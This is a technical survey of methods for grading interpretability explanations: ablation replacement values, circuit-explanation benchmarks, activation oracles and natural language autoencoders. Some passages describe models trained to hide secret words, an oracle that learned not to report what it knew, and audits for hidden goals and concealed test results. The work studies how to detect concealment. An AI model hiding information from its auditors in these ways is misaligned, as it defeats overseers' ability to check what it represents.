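The sign of an ablation effect can depend on the replacement value. Suppose each unit of a component's activation adds 1 to the output, and the activation is 4 on the current prompt and 6 on average. Replacing it with zero lowers the output by 4, while replacing it with the average raises the output by 2. The gradient is +1 in both cases, so a correct prediction must also use the change in activation, which is −4 for the zero replacement and +2 for the average.

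In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much this matters in flyvis, a neural network that models the fruit fly's visual system. The network has only 604 classes of connection, so Dhawan could ablate every class and compare the measured effects with gradient predictions. The table gives averages over ten trained versions of the network and two behaviours. In both rows, the real intervention replaced a connection's signal with its average on other stimuli.

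| Replacement value assumed by the prediction | Rank correlation with measured effects | AUROC for the 20 most important connections |
|---|---|---|
| Average on other stimuli | 0.872 | 0.970 |
| Zero | 0.126 | 0.933 |

The AUROC is lenient about the mismatch because predictions made for the wrong intervention still rank the most important connections highly. The rank correlation, which uses the order of all 604 effects, shows that those predictions are almost useless for comparing effects. The figures may differ between a small vision network and a language model, but the arithmetic of the edit is the same. A claim that ablating a component lowers the output should therefore specify the replacement value.

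### When an intervention misleads

Gradient predictions assume a small edit. If the output is 2x − x³ and x is 1, the gradient is −1, so the output is predicted to rise by 1 when x is set to 0, but it falls from 1 to 0. When Guo and colleagues pushed a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, the gradient prediction was off by more than half its own size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that distance, it was off by that much in 65% to 74% of cases. Evaluators should measure the effect at the strength they intend to use.

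Large interventions also put the model in states that ordinary text may never produce. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the output stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of words that were already the most likely. Other words gained substantially only as the text broke down. An effect that appears only under such strong interventions is weak evidence about the feature's normal role. Comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length shows whether the particular vector matters or any equally large push would do the same.

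A missing effect does not prove that a component does nothing, because a backup component may have taken over, as happens with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Liu also cites McKenzie and colleagues, who identified circuits that counteract steering.

A probe used only for detection doesn't have to steer the model. Liu used a related probe, trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, to decide when the model should withhold its answer. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.610, but when the model answered only the 60% of questions on which the probe was most confident, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. The relevant test for that use is how many wrong answers the probe catches and how many right ones it withholds.

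## Grading written explanations of roles and activations

An intervention can check a claim such as "this head lowers the logit of 'Mary'". Written explanations often contain stronger claims, for instance that a head copies a name or that an activation reflects a plan to deceive the user. Evaluators usually score these explanations by having a person or an LLM compare them with a reference answer, so the score depends on which mistakes that judge penalizes.

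### Tags and descriptions in AgenticInterpBench

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench to test how well language models explain circuits. It contains 84 small networks with 163 circuit components in total. Each network does a simple job, such as sorting a list or counting tokens. Other researchers had compiled the networks from short programs and retrained them to resemble naturally trained ones, while keeping each program step in a known component. The program therefore gives the correct answer for every component.

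An agent receives a circuit and five examples of its inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role and tests the proposal by intervention, with up to three attempts. It then writes a one-sentence description and picks one of five tags.

| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
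| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

An agent that always answered "mapper" would score 72/163, or 0.44. It could score higher by using only the component's type. All the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and all the other components are MLPs, the parts of a network that process each position separately. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would score 104/163, or 0.64.

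Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each mark every description 0, 1 or 2, and the lower mark counts. The table rescales these marks to run from 0 to 1. Its second column shows how much of the gap between 0.64 and a perfect score each agent closed, as a fraction of that gap.

| Model behind the agent | Tag accuracy | Gain over the rule | Description quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
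| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Qwen's descriptions score less than half as much as Claude's, but its tag accuracy is only a little lower. That accuracy barely beats a rule that ignores what the components do. Tag accuracy also misses many errors of direction and sign. A component that is active on the letter x and one that is active on everything except x are both indicators, so an agent could confuse the two and still get full marks for the tag.

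The description score is stricter, but a mean of 0.58 doesn't show how many descriptions were fully correct. A mark of 1 also doesn't show whether a description was vague or included a false claim. A false claim could lead an engineer to make the wrong change, while a vague description gives them too little to act on.

The GPT-5.4 judge was stricter on average for three of the four agents. It gave Claude's descriptions an average of 0.59, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.68, so the combined score of 0.58 mostly reflects the GPT-5.4 judge's scores. For Qwen, the two judges' averages were almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.27.

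Khan and colleagues also compared the judges with people on 68 descriptions and found a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The weighting treats a disagreement between scores of 1 and 2 as half as serious as one between 0 and 2. That makes sense for an ordered scale, but it gives partial credit when a judge and a person disagree about whether a description is correct or contains a false claim. A table of how often the judges gave 2 where people gave 1 would be more informative.

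### A false mechanism that earns half marks

One "partially correct" description is of a network that reports, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages these marks over all positions so far. The agent correctly wrote that the head computes the running fraction, but added that it attends more to positions with an x, when in fact its attention is uniform.

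Taken literally, the false detail would break the mechanism. After the tokens x, c and a, equal weights of 1/3 give the right answer, 1/3. If the x got twice the weight of each other token, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the head would output 1/2. If the x got all the weight, the head would output 1.

The mark of 1 is reasonable for a reader who wants to know roughly what the head does, but someone planning an intervention needs to know where it attends. The description implies that making the head's attention uniform would change its output, but this would have almost no effect. The agent didn't test where the head attends. It ablated the head and checked whether the fraction changed, which shows only that the head matters.

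Judges who see only the final text can't tell whether the agent tested its claims. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4's description score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and Claude's from 0.58 to 0.51. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without the fixed procedure. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in 4. Yet it identified what the circuits do as often as the structured agent, in 76.7% of cases. A high score for identifying what a circuit does is therefore weak evidence that an agent has studied the mechanism.

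### Ten components in a real model

Khan and colleagues then tried their agent on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Three people marked the descriptions of ten components, and the majority decided each verdict. The last two columns show the results rescored with and without half marks for partly correct answers.

| Model behind the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Half marks | No partial credit |
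|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The models would rank in the same order for any partial credit between 0 and 1, because Claude has the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones, while Gemini has the fewest correct and the most wrong. But the scores would change enough that an auditor who required 0.70 would accept GPT-5.4's explanations if partly correct answers earned half marks and reject them if those answers earned nothing.

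Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark and by far the worst here. Ten components are too few for precise estimates, but Gemini probably scored badly because it often mistook statistical links for causes, which is a role error. Khan and colleagues deliberately kept four components that seem related to the answer but have little or no effect when removed alone. For example, one late MLP has the strongest statistical link to the answer of any single MLP, yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. The benchmark does little to expose this error, because every component in it carries out a step of the program.

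The circuit also contains a head, 16.1, that looks idle but carries information about the third number, though only as a second backup. Once two stronger heads are disabled, removing head 16.1 cuts accuracy from 41.4% to 12.1%. "Carries the third number" and "has no effect" are both partly right, so a reference answer has to include the conditions under which the role applies.

### Matching descriptions to published roles

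Naturally trained models have no program to check explanations against, so evaluators often use published explanations as the reference. Haklay and colleagues did this for six circuits. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, described each component, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. A description counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the component's published role.

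Asking a judge to match a description to the closest role on a list turns an open question into multiple choice. The papers list between two and seven roles, so random guessing would be right half the time on the shortest list and one time in seven on the longest. The judge may also overlook a reversed detail. If only one role on the list involves lowering a name's logit, a description that gets the name wrong can still match that role.

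The published answers are not always right either. Earlier researchers called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A judge grading against the published label could mark down an agent that reported this accurately and would reward one that repeated the label. The reference answer needs a stated scope, such as "on these prompts" or "in most cases", before a judge can mark disagreements fairly.

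An agent may also recall published roles instead of working them out from evidence. When asked directly, Claude listed the heads in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit and their roles without running any experiment. During the evaluation it never mentioned recognising the task, its explanations mostly avoided the paper's terms, and they didn't match the published roles perfectly. So fresh wording and a few mistakes don't rule out recall.

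Haklay and colleagues mixed real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to test how much the agent relied on its experiments. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because the agent could still see the pattern through the noise or because it was filling the gaps from memory. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

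Khan and colleagues reduced the risk by leaving the Mary-and-John task out of their benchmark. For the Llama circuit, they relied on a paper that came out after the agents' reported training cutoff. That protection is temporary, because the training data of later models can include the same paper.

### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream. The distance between the two heads is the average change in the model's predictions across the two swaps.

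The agent's explanation enters through its grouping of the heads. Let a be a head's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. If the agent puts it in the wrong group and the two distances swap, it scores −0.67. The table gives averages for five circuits. The last column gives the rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between the score of an agent's grouping and that grouping's agreement with the published one.

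| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The test clearly separates sensible groupings from random ones. It is less useful for finer comparisons, because even the published groups score close to zero on coloured objects, and on Pythia the score is almost unrelated to agreement with the published groups. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that can also help choose between repeated runs of the same agent.

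The swap test should detect when a suppressing head is wrongly grouped with heads that promote the answer, because exchanging its weights with one of theirs would change the output. But the test doesn't use the written descriptions. If an agent grouped every head correctly but reversed the labels "promotes the answer" and "suppresses the answer", its score would stay the same. An evaluator still has to ablate at least one head in each group to check the sign of its effect.

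### Systems that put activations into words

Some newer tools describe activations rather than components. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as why that model is about to change its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) discusses two common faults in the answers. Some are too vague to be false, and others contain invented details. A grader that penalises only false claims favours vague answers, but rewarding detail encourages invention.

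A correct answer can also be uninformative about the model's reasoning. The oracle may use the activations to work out roughly what text the model was reading, then answer from that text, as any reader could. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion. To make text inversion harder, they wrote training questions about a later part of the model's reasoning and gave the oracle activations from an earlier part.

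A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being given questions about them. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Developers train the pair to make the second vector match the first, without human descriptions of what the activations mean. They first train both models on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which helps keep the descriptions in readable English.

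### Why reconstruction tolerates invented details

The training goal depends on the angle θ between the original vector and the reconstruction. In the version that Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe, the loss is

2 × (1 − cos θ)

The error is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for an unrelated vector and 4 for the exact opposite, so a complete reversal is the worst possible result. Reversing a single detail may add little error, because that detail may account for only a small part of the vector.

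Suppose an activation has a component of 0.98 for the topic (a loan between two people) and a component of 0.2 for who lent to whom. If the reconstructor handles the two components separately, the losses are as follows.

| Description | Loss |
|---|---|
| Right topic, right lender | 0 |
| Right topic, lender not mentioned | 0.04 |
| Right topic, unrelated invented detail instead of the lender | 0.08 |
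| Right topic, lender and borrower reversed | 0.16 |
| Unrelated topic | 2 |

The reversal increases the loss more than leaving out the lender does, but only 8% as much as getting the topic wrong. In a real system, the invented detail could even lower the loss if its wording happened to move the reconstruction closer to the original.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a further weakness in scoring explanations by reconstruction. Suppose a description narrows an activation down to two exactly opposite vectors that are equally likely. Their average is zero, so no reconstruction can get an expected loss below 2, the same as for an unrelated vector. The description therefore gets no credit for ruling out almost every other vector. Guessing one of the two also gives an expected loss of 2, since the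 loss is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. A verbalizer that has identified the right line but not the sign thus has no incentive to report that the sign is uncertain.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a second model remove the noise. The noisy vector usually gives some hint of the sign, and the description can then rule out other candidates, so partial information earns a reward. The reward still depends on whether a claim makes the activation easier to recover, not on whether the claim is true.

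### Counting unsupported claims

To measure how much the descriptions made up, Lek and colleagues had an LLM judge split each one into individual claims and compare them with the model's input text. The judge labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The assertion risk is the share of claims labelled contradicted or unsupported. Separately, a judge given only the description answered questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense.

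| Model described | Autoencoder | Accuracy on questions | Assertion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released by Anthropic | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained with the usual goal | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released by Anthropic | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained with the usual goal | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |

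Within each model, accuracy on the questions hardly differs, but assertion risk varies by more than 20 percentage points. The questions are lenient toward invented claims because a judge can answer them from the few correct ones. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the source text gives the real name behind a musician's stage name. The description correctly says that the text is about someone's real name, but then gives several names, all wrong.

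Invention also increased during training. An index combining assertion risk with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 for three models. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, so these figures alone don't show that better reconstruction causes invention. The comparison with Flow-NLA is better evidence that the training goal matters, although other differences between the two procedures could contribute.

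Assertion risk is limited because the judge checks claims against the text, not the model's internal state. If a model is planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", a description that reports the plan would count as unsupported until the word appears. Auditors looking for hidden goals are interested in this kind of claim. Contradicted claims about the text are clear errors, but an unsupported claim about a plan needs an experiment to test it, so the two should be counted separately.

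### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text picks out the right activation, and that a text can do this while being wrong not only in its details but also about what the activation does.

A description might have two parts. The first says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can find the vector from the first part alone, deleting the second does not change the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only if the new words change the reconstruction.

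An intervention can test the second part. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation predicted this change, and a wrong explanation probably would not have.

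The Anthropic team that introduced natural language autoencoders edited a description, replacing the claim that even numbers are rewarded with the claim that they are penalised. They turned both versions into vectors and steered the model with the difference, which changed its outputs. The wording therefore carried some information about the model's behaviour. This seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, who reply that the evidence came from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the result doesn't show whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

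The same team also deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject. The result also shows that truth helps somewhat, although the trends were noisy. But all the claims tested were about the input text, not what the activation does, so the result does not affect the main argument.

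A good reconstruction is not enough to support a claim about function, although most such claims could still be true. For an auditor, a description such as "the model believes this is a test" is a hypothesis, and the reconstruction score adds little to its credibility.

### Coarse and fine marks for the same answers

The errors a lenient judge hides are easiest to measure when the right answer is a single word. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. The researchers then used activation oracles to identify the word from the models' activations. The strict score required the exact word, while the lenient score, from an LLM judge, also accepted close clues and related words.

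| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact or related | Accepted answers without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% | 5% |
| A model hiding another word | 71% | 86% | 17% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% | 31% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every exact answer. Both marks rank the oracles in the same order, but the lenient one is least reliable for the worst oracle, where nearly a third of the accepted answers didn't contain the word.

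These figures are for models that were trained only on the game and would give hints. With models trained to refuse such requests, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. In this experiment, the oracle trained on the suspect model's own activations was the least able to name the secret. A probe could still find the word inside that oracle, so it had learned not to report information it contained. This is a warning for auditors, who might naturally train an oracle this way.

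Repeated sampling can also make a score more lenient. Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for similar secret words in the difference between a trained model's activations and the original's. In one experiment, they counted a success if any of four descriptions mentioned the word. If each description has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it, the success rate is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. That measure suits an auditor who reads all four descriptions and can recognise the right one, but an auditor who doesn't know the word has to choose among four candidates.

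Requiring an oracle's samples to agree removes invented answers that vary from sample to sample, but it would keep consistent errors. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. If an oracle consistently reversed who is deceiving whom, all ten samples would agree and the error would pass the filter.

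Scoring a description by whether it mentions the right word can reward one that gets the word's role wrong. "The model is talking about the moon" and "the model is hiding the word 'moon'" get the same mark, though only the second says that the word is being hidden. Blasi Núñez and colleagues saw a related trade-off when they trained a verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B with a bonus for naming the secret word. On seven new models, mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Over the same training, vocabulary about secrets and hints fell by an average of 9 percentage points. With Gemma-3-12B, mentions of the secret rose only slightly and such vocabulary increased, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

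They also checked how often each word appeared in descriptions of the wrong models. "Book" appeared for nearly all of them, so the verbalizer's success on the model that was hiding "book" meant little. This control takes almost no extra work, since it reuses descriptions the evaluator already has.

For broad behaviours, a judge has to decide what counts as the same behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a military subject comes up. One language model guessed the quirk from an oracle's answers, and another, which was given the quirk, judged the guess. The submarine quirk has a trigger and a reaction, so "the model likes submarines" gets only the reaction right. Scoring the two separately would show whether an explanation identifies the trigger. An auditor who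 knew a model's harmful reaction but not its trigger could test the wrong prompts and conclude that the model was safe.

Szablewski and colleagues also found that the score depends strongly on how researchers create the test model. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk and 16.3% of the time for models that learned it by imitating another model's outputs, although both groups showed the quirk about equally often. Accuracy on one set of test models is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on a model whose unwanted behaviour arose in some other way.

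### Testing signs and who did what to whom

Some experiments test whether a description gets a sign or a role right. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words, as in "Greece" plus "Paris" minus "Athens", where the expected result is "France". The verbalizers had never seen such combinations in training. They named the expected word in 80% to 87% of descriptions and the added words in 27% to 78%, but almost never the subtracted word. "Greece" and "Athens" are closely related, so a tool that ignored signs would probably mention both. This is good evidence that verbalizers respond to the sign of a vector, at least for single words, but it doesn't show that they can keep track of roles within a sentence.

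Lek and colleagues address roles by pairing texts that share most of their words but differ in the answer to a question. For example, they pair "Alice lent Bob a book" with "Bob lent Alice a book" and ask who lent the book. A judge that sees only a description assigns a probability to the right answer for one of the texts. Let p be that probability when the judge sees the text's own description, and q the probability when it sees the description of the other text in the pair. The score is log(p/q).

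| Description | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right lender | 0.9 | 0.1 | +2.2 |
| Says only that someone lent a book | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reverses lender and borrower | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.2 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that the score penalizes role errors. A description that names only the topic scores zero, and one that reverses the roles scores below zero. During ordinary training, Lek and colleagues' average score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model. So the descriptions became better at distinguishing similar texts even as their unsupported claims increased.

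That average covers twelve kinds of question, including topic, sentiment and tense, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions confuse the people involved. It could also hide reversals. If 75% of pairs scored +2.2 and 25% scored −2.2, the average would be a respectable 1.1 even though a quarter of the descriptions were backwards. The share of pairs with a negative score would show how often descriptions are reversed.

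Word order also needs a control, because the lender comes first in both example sentences. A tool that always named the first person mentioned would get both right without representing who lent the book. Adding two sentences with "borrowed" removes this shortcut.

| Text | Lender | First person mentioned | Always "Alice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lent Bob a book | Alice | Right | Right |
| Bob borrowed a book from Alice | Alice | Wrong | Right |
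| Bob lent Alice a book | Bob | Right | Wrong |
| Alice borrowed a book from Bob | Bob | Wrong | Wrong |

Both shortcuts get half of the questions right. If the evaluator gives credit only when all four answers are right, both score zero. A safety audit could use the same design with conversations in which either the model hides a test result from the user or the user hides one from the model. A description such as "one party is concealing a test result" would be right about the topic every time, but the auditor could not tell from it whether the model was concealing the result.

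## Putting together a stricter evaluation and reporting it

The lender test gives credit only when all four answers are right. An evaluator can score a whole explanation the same way, in eight steps.

1. State what people will use the explanations for.
2. List the fields that must be right for that use.
3. Fix the marking rule before seeing any results.
4. Plant errors in those fields and check that the marks fall.
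5. Score explanation-free rules and shuffled explanations on the same items.
6. Mark each field separately, then count the explanations with every field right.
7. Report the worst group beside the mean.
8. Publish the marks for every item.

### Matching the checks to the use

| Use | Errors that matter most | Check that catches them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates for further study | Wrong concept, missed components | Recall on components whose role is already known, including suppressing ones |
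| Monitoring | Reversed reading, wrong party, missed kinds of case | Recall at a fixed false positive rate for each kind of case, with the probe's sign fixed beforehand |
| Editing a model | Wrong sign, wrong function, damage to other tasks | Ablation or steering at the planned strength, next to a matched control |
| Supporting a safety claim | All of these, and rare reversals | Share with every field right, worst group, upper limit on the rate of reversals |

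A reversed sign can ruin an edit but does little harm in a search for candidates, because a later experiment will reveal it.

The check also has to fit the exact claim. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, which can add and subtract clock times. Ablating five attention heads damaged its answers to time problems much more than its answers to other problems. A classifier could read the type of problem from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

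The fourth result shows that the head carried something about the context, not the instruction to add, even though the first three seem to support the claim that it signals which operation to perform. When Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The first three results are enough for someone looking for heads that matter to time problems, but someone hoping to switch the model from subtraction to addition needs the fourth. Quirke ran this full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so other components may still carry such an instruction.

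### Fixing the rule in advance

A useful rule gives every field one of four marks: right, reversed, wrong in another way, or not stated. GPT-5's description of head 10.7 would be marked right on the head lowering a name's logit, wrong in another way on which name, and reversed on whether this helps the answer. The rule should also cover disagreements between judges, for instance by keeping the lower mark. It should cover missing answers too. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about flowcharts, was missing 11 of 720 responses and reported accuracy as a range from 27.2% to 28.8%, counting the missing answers first as all wrong and then as all right.

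Even a strict scoring rule needs to be chosen early. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) compared ways of giving AI agents the documentation they need to answer questions from a database. Ye's first scorer was stricter than the benchmark's own, and on a 12-task pilot it produced a statistically significant win for one method that disappeared under the official scoring rules.

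Trying several scores and reporting only the one that worked has a similar effect. If 14 useless tests each have an independent 5% chance of a positive result, the chance that at least one comes out positive is 51%. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, guards against this by splitting the items into three sets: one for building the method, one for choosing the remaining settings, and one for a final test that the researcher analyses once. The researcher can redesign the method after a failure on the first set, but must accept a failure on the third as the final result.

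### Planted errors and baselines

Evaluators should plant errors in details that the intended use depends on. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a text version of a flowchart that was correct except for one reversed arrow. The model gave the original answer 3.5% of the time when the question depended on that arrow and 92.4% of the time when it didn't. Evaluators can test explanation scores the same way by reversing a sign that matters to the intended use in one copy of an explanation and making an equally small reversal in a detail that doesn't matter in another. If the score falls by the same amount for both, it penalizes false details in general but gives the important one no extra weight.

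Baselines need to be scored by the same rule as the explanations, because partial credit changes the score that guessing gets. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines Vietnam's school-leaving exam, where some questions consist of four true-or-false statements. Getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1 point. A student who flips a coin for each statement earns an average of 0.306 points per question. A better baseline uses regularities in the answer key. Answering true, true, false, false to every question, without reading any, beat coin-flipping on 18 of 20 exams. For feature explanations, the equivalent baseline always gives the most common sign.

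For vectors, the shuffled baseline has to receive the same training as the real vector. Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model uses the cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick that option, but three of the four models attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

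Eftekharizadeh then fitted a vector that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Intervening on this vector while the model explained itself had a clear effect, larger than that of a random vector with matching geometry. But a vector fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so at most 39% of it could depend on what the expert had said. Using the random vector alone as a control would not have revealed this. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish a causal link, since the model might use the information in a way the intervention didn't reach.

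### Average marks and joint marks

Suppose an evaluator marks 200 feature explanations. The concept is right in 90% of them, the sign in 80% and the role in 75%, so the mean is 81.7%. An engineer who wants to edit the model needs all three to be right in the same explanation, and the mean doesn't determine how often that happens.

| How the errors overlap | Mean of the three fields | All three right |
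|---|---|---|
| No explanation has more than one error | 81.7% | 45% |
| Errors in different fields are independent | 81.7% | 54% |
| Every explanation with a concept or sign error also has a role error | 81.7% | 75% |

The limits follow from the error rates of 10%, 20% and 25%. If the errors never overlap, 55% of explanations contain one (10 + 20 + 25). If they overlap as much as possible, only the 25% with a role error contain any. For any number of fields, the joint share is at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates (or 0, if that is negative) and at most 1 minus the largest error rate.

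Real errors can overlap a good deal. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of statements correctly and got all four statements right on 81.0% of questions. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be 0.926⁴, or 73.5%. Multiplying the field scores together is therefore also unreliable, and the evaluator has to count the items on which every field is correct.

Suppose the count is 120 of the 200 explanations, or 60%. The next table splits the explanations by whether the feature really raises or lowers the chance of a refusal.

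| True effect | Explanations | Sign right | Sign right if the answer is always "raises" | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises | 160 | 150 (94%) | 160 (100%) | 112 (70%) |
| Lowers | 40 | 10 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 8 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |

The overall figures hide two problems. The explainer's score of 80% for signs is no better than that of a rule that ignores the input, and an auditor looking for features that weaken refusals would get the wrong sign for most of them.

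The evaluator should choose the groups beforehand and keep them fairly large. If 20 groups of 10 explanations each have a true success rate of 60%, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one scores 30% or less by luck.

### Sampling error and rare reversals

For a share p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a share of 60% from 200 items, the margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between 53% and 67%. Halving the margin takes 800 items. Estimates for small groups are much less certain, and this formula becomes inaccurate for them. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives a plausible range of about 10% to 35% for 8 out of 40.

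Finding no reversed explanations in a sample only puts an upper limit on how common they are. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent explanations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on r of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 60 explanations the limit is 4.9%, which would mean almost 500 reversed explanations in a set of 10,000. To support a claim that fewer than 1% are reversed, an evaluator needs to check 299 explanations and find none reversed.

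These limits assume that the judge catches every reversal. If it catches only half of a set of planted errors, the limit for 60 explanations doubles to nearly 10%. Quirke similarly counts a result of zero as evidence only when the experiment has passed predefined checks that it could have detected an effect.

The items also have to be independent. Twenty explanations of heads in one circuit may share a single misunderstanding, so they carry less information than twenty from different circuits. Zhang and colleagues had three questions for each flowchart, and they calculated their intervals by resampling whole flowcharts.

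Two explainers should describe the same features, because the informative cases are those where only one of them is right. McNemar's test compares how many of these cases each explainer gets right. If one explainer is right in all six such cases, the two-sided p-value is 0.03, but if there are only five, it is 0.06. In a pilot as small as Ye's, a single verdict can therefore change whether a result counts as significant.

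### The case for partial credit

Some strict rules mark answers wrong over differences that don't matter. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) scored twelve language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Most of the answers were open-ended, and a rule that compares strings of text can reject "19,000 crore" because the reference has "Rs. 19,000 crore". The rank correlation between the models' scores under this rule and under an LLM judge was −0.273, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The judge reclassified as correct 93.9% of the errors of the model that came last under string matching. The judge can make mistakes too, but a ranking that depends this much on the scorer is a poor guide to which model reasons best.

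A scoring rule can be strict about signs without being strict about wording. "Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a repeated name" and "head 10.7 lowers the logit of a predicted word that already appears in the text" are both true, but the second is more general. A good rule accepts both and marks the more general behaviour as "not stated" in the first.

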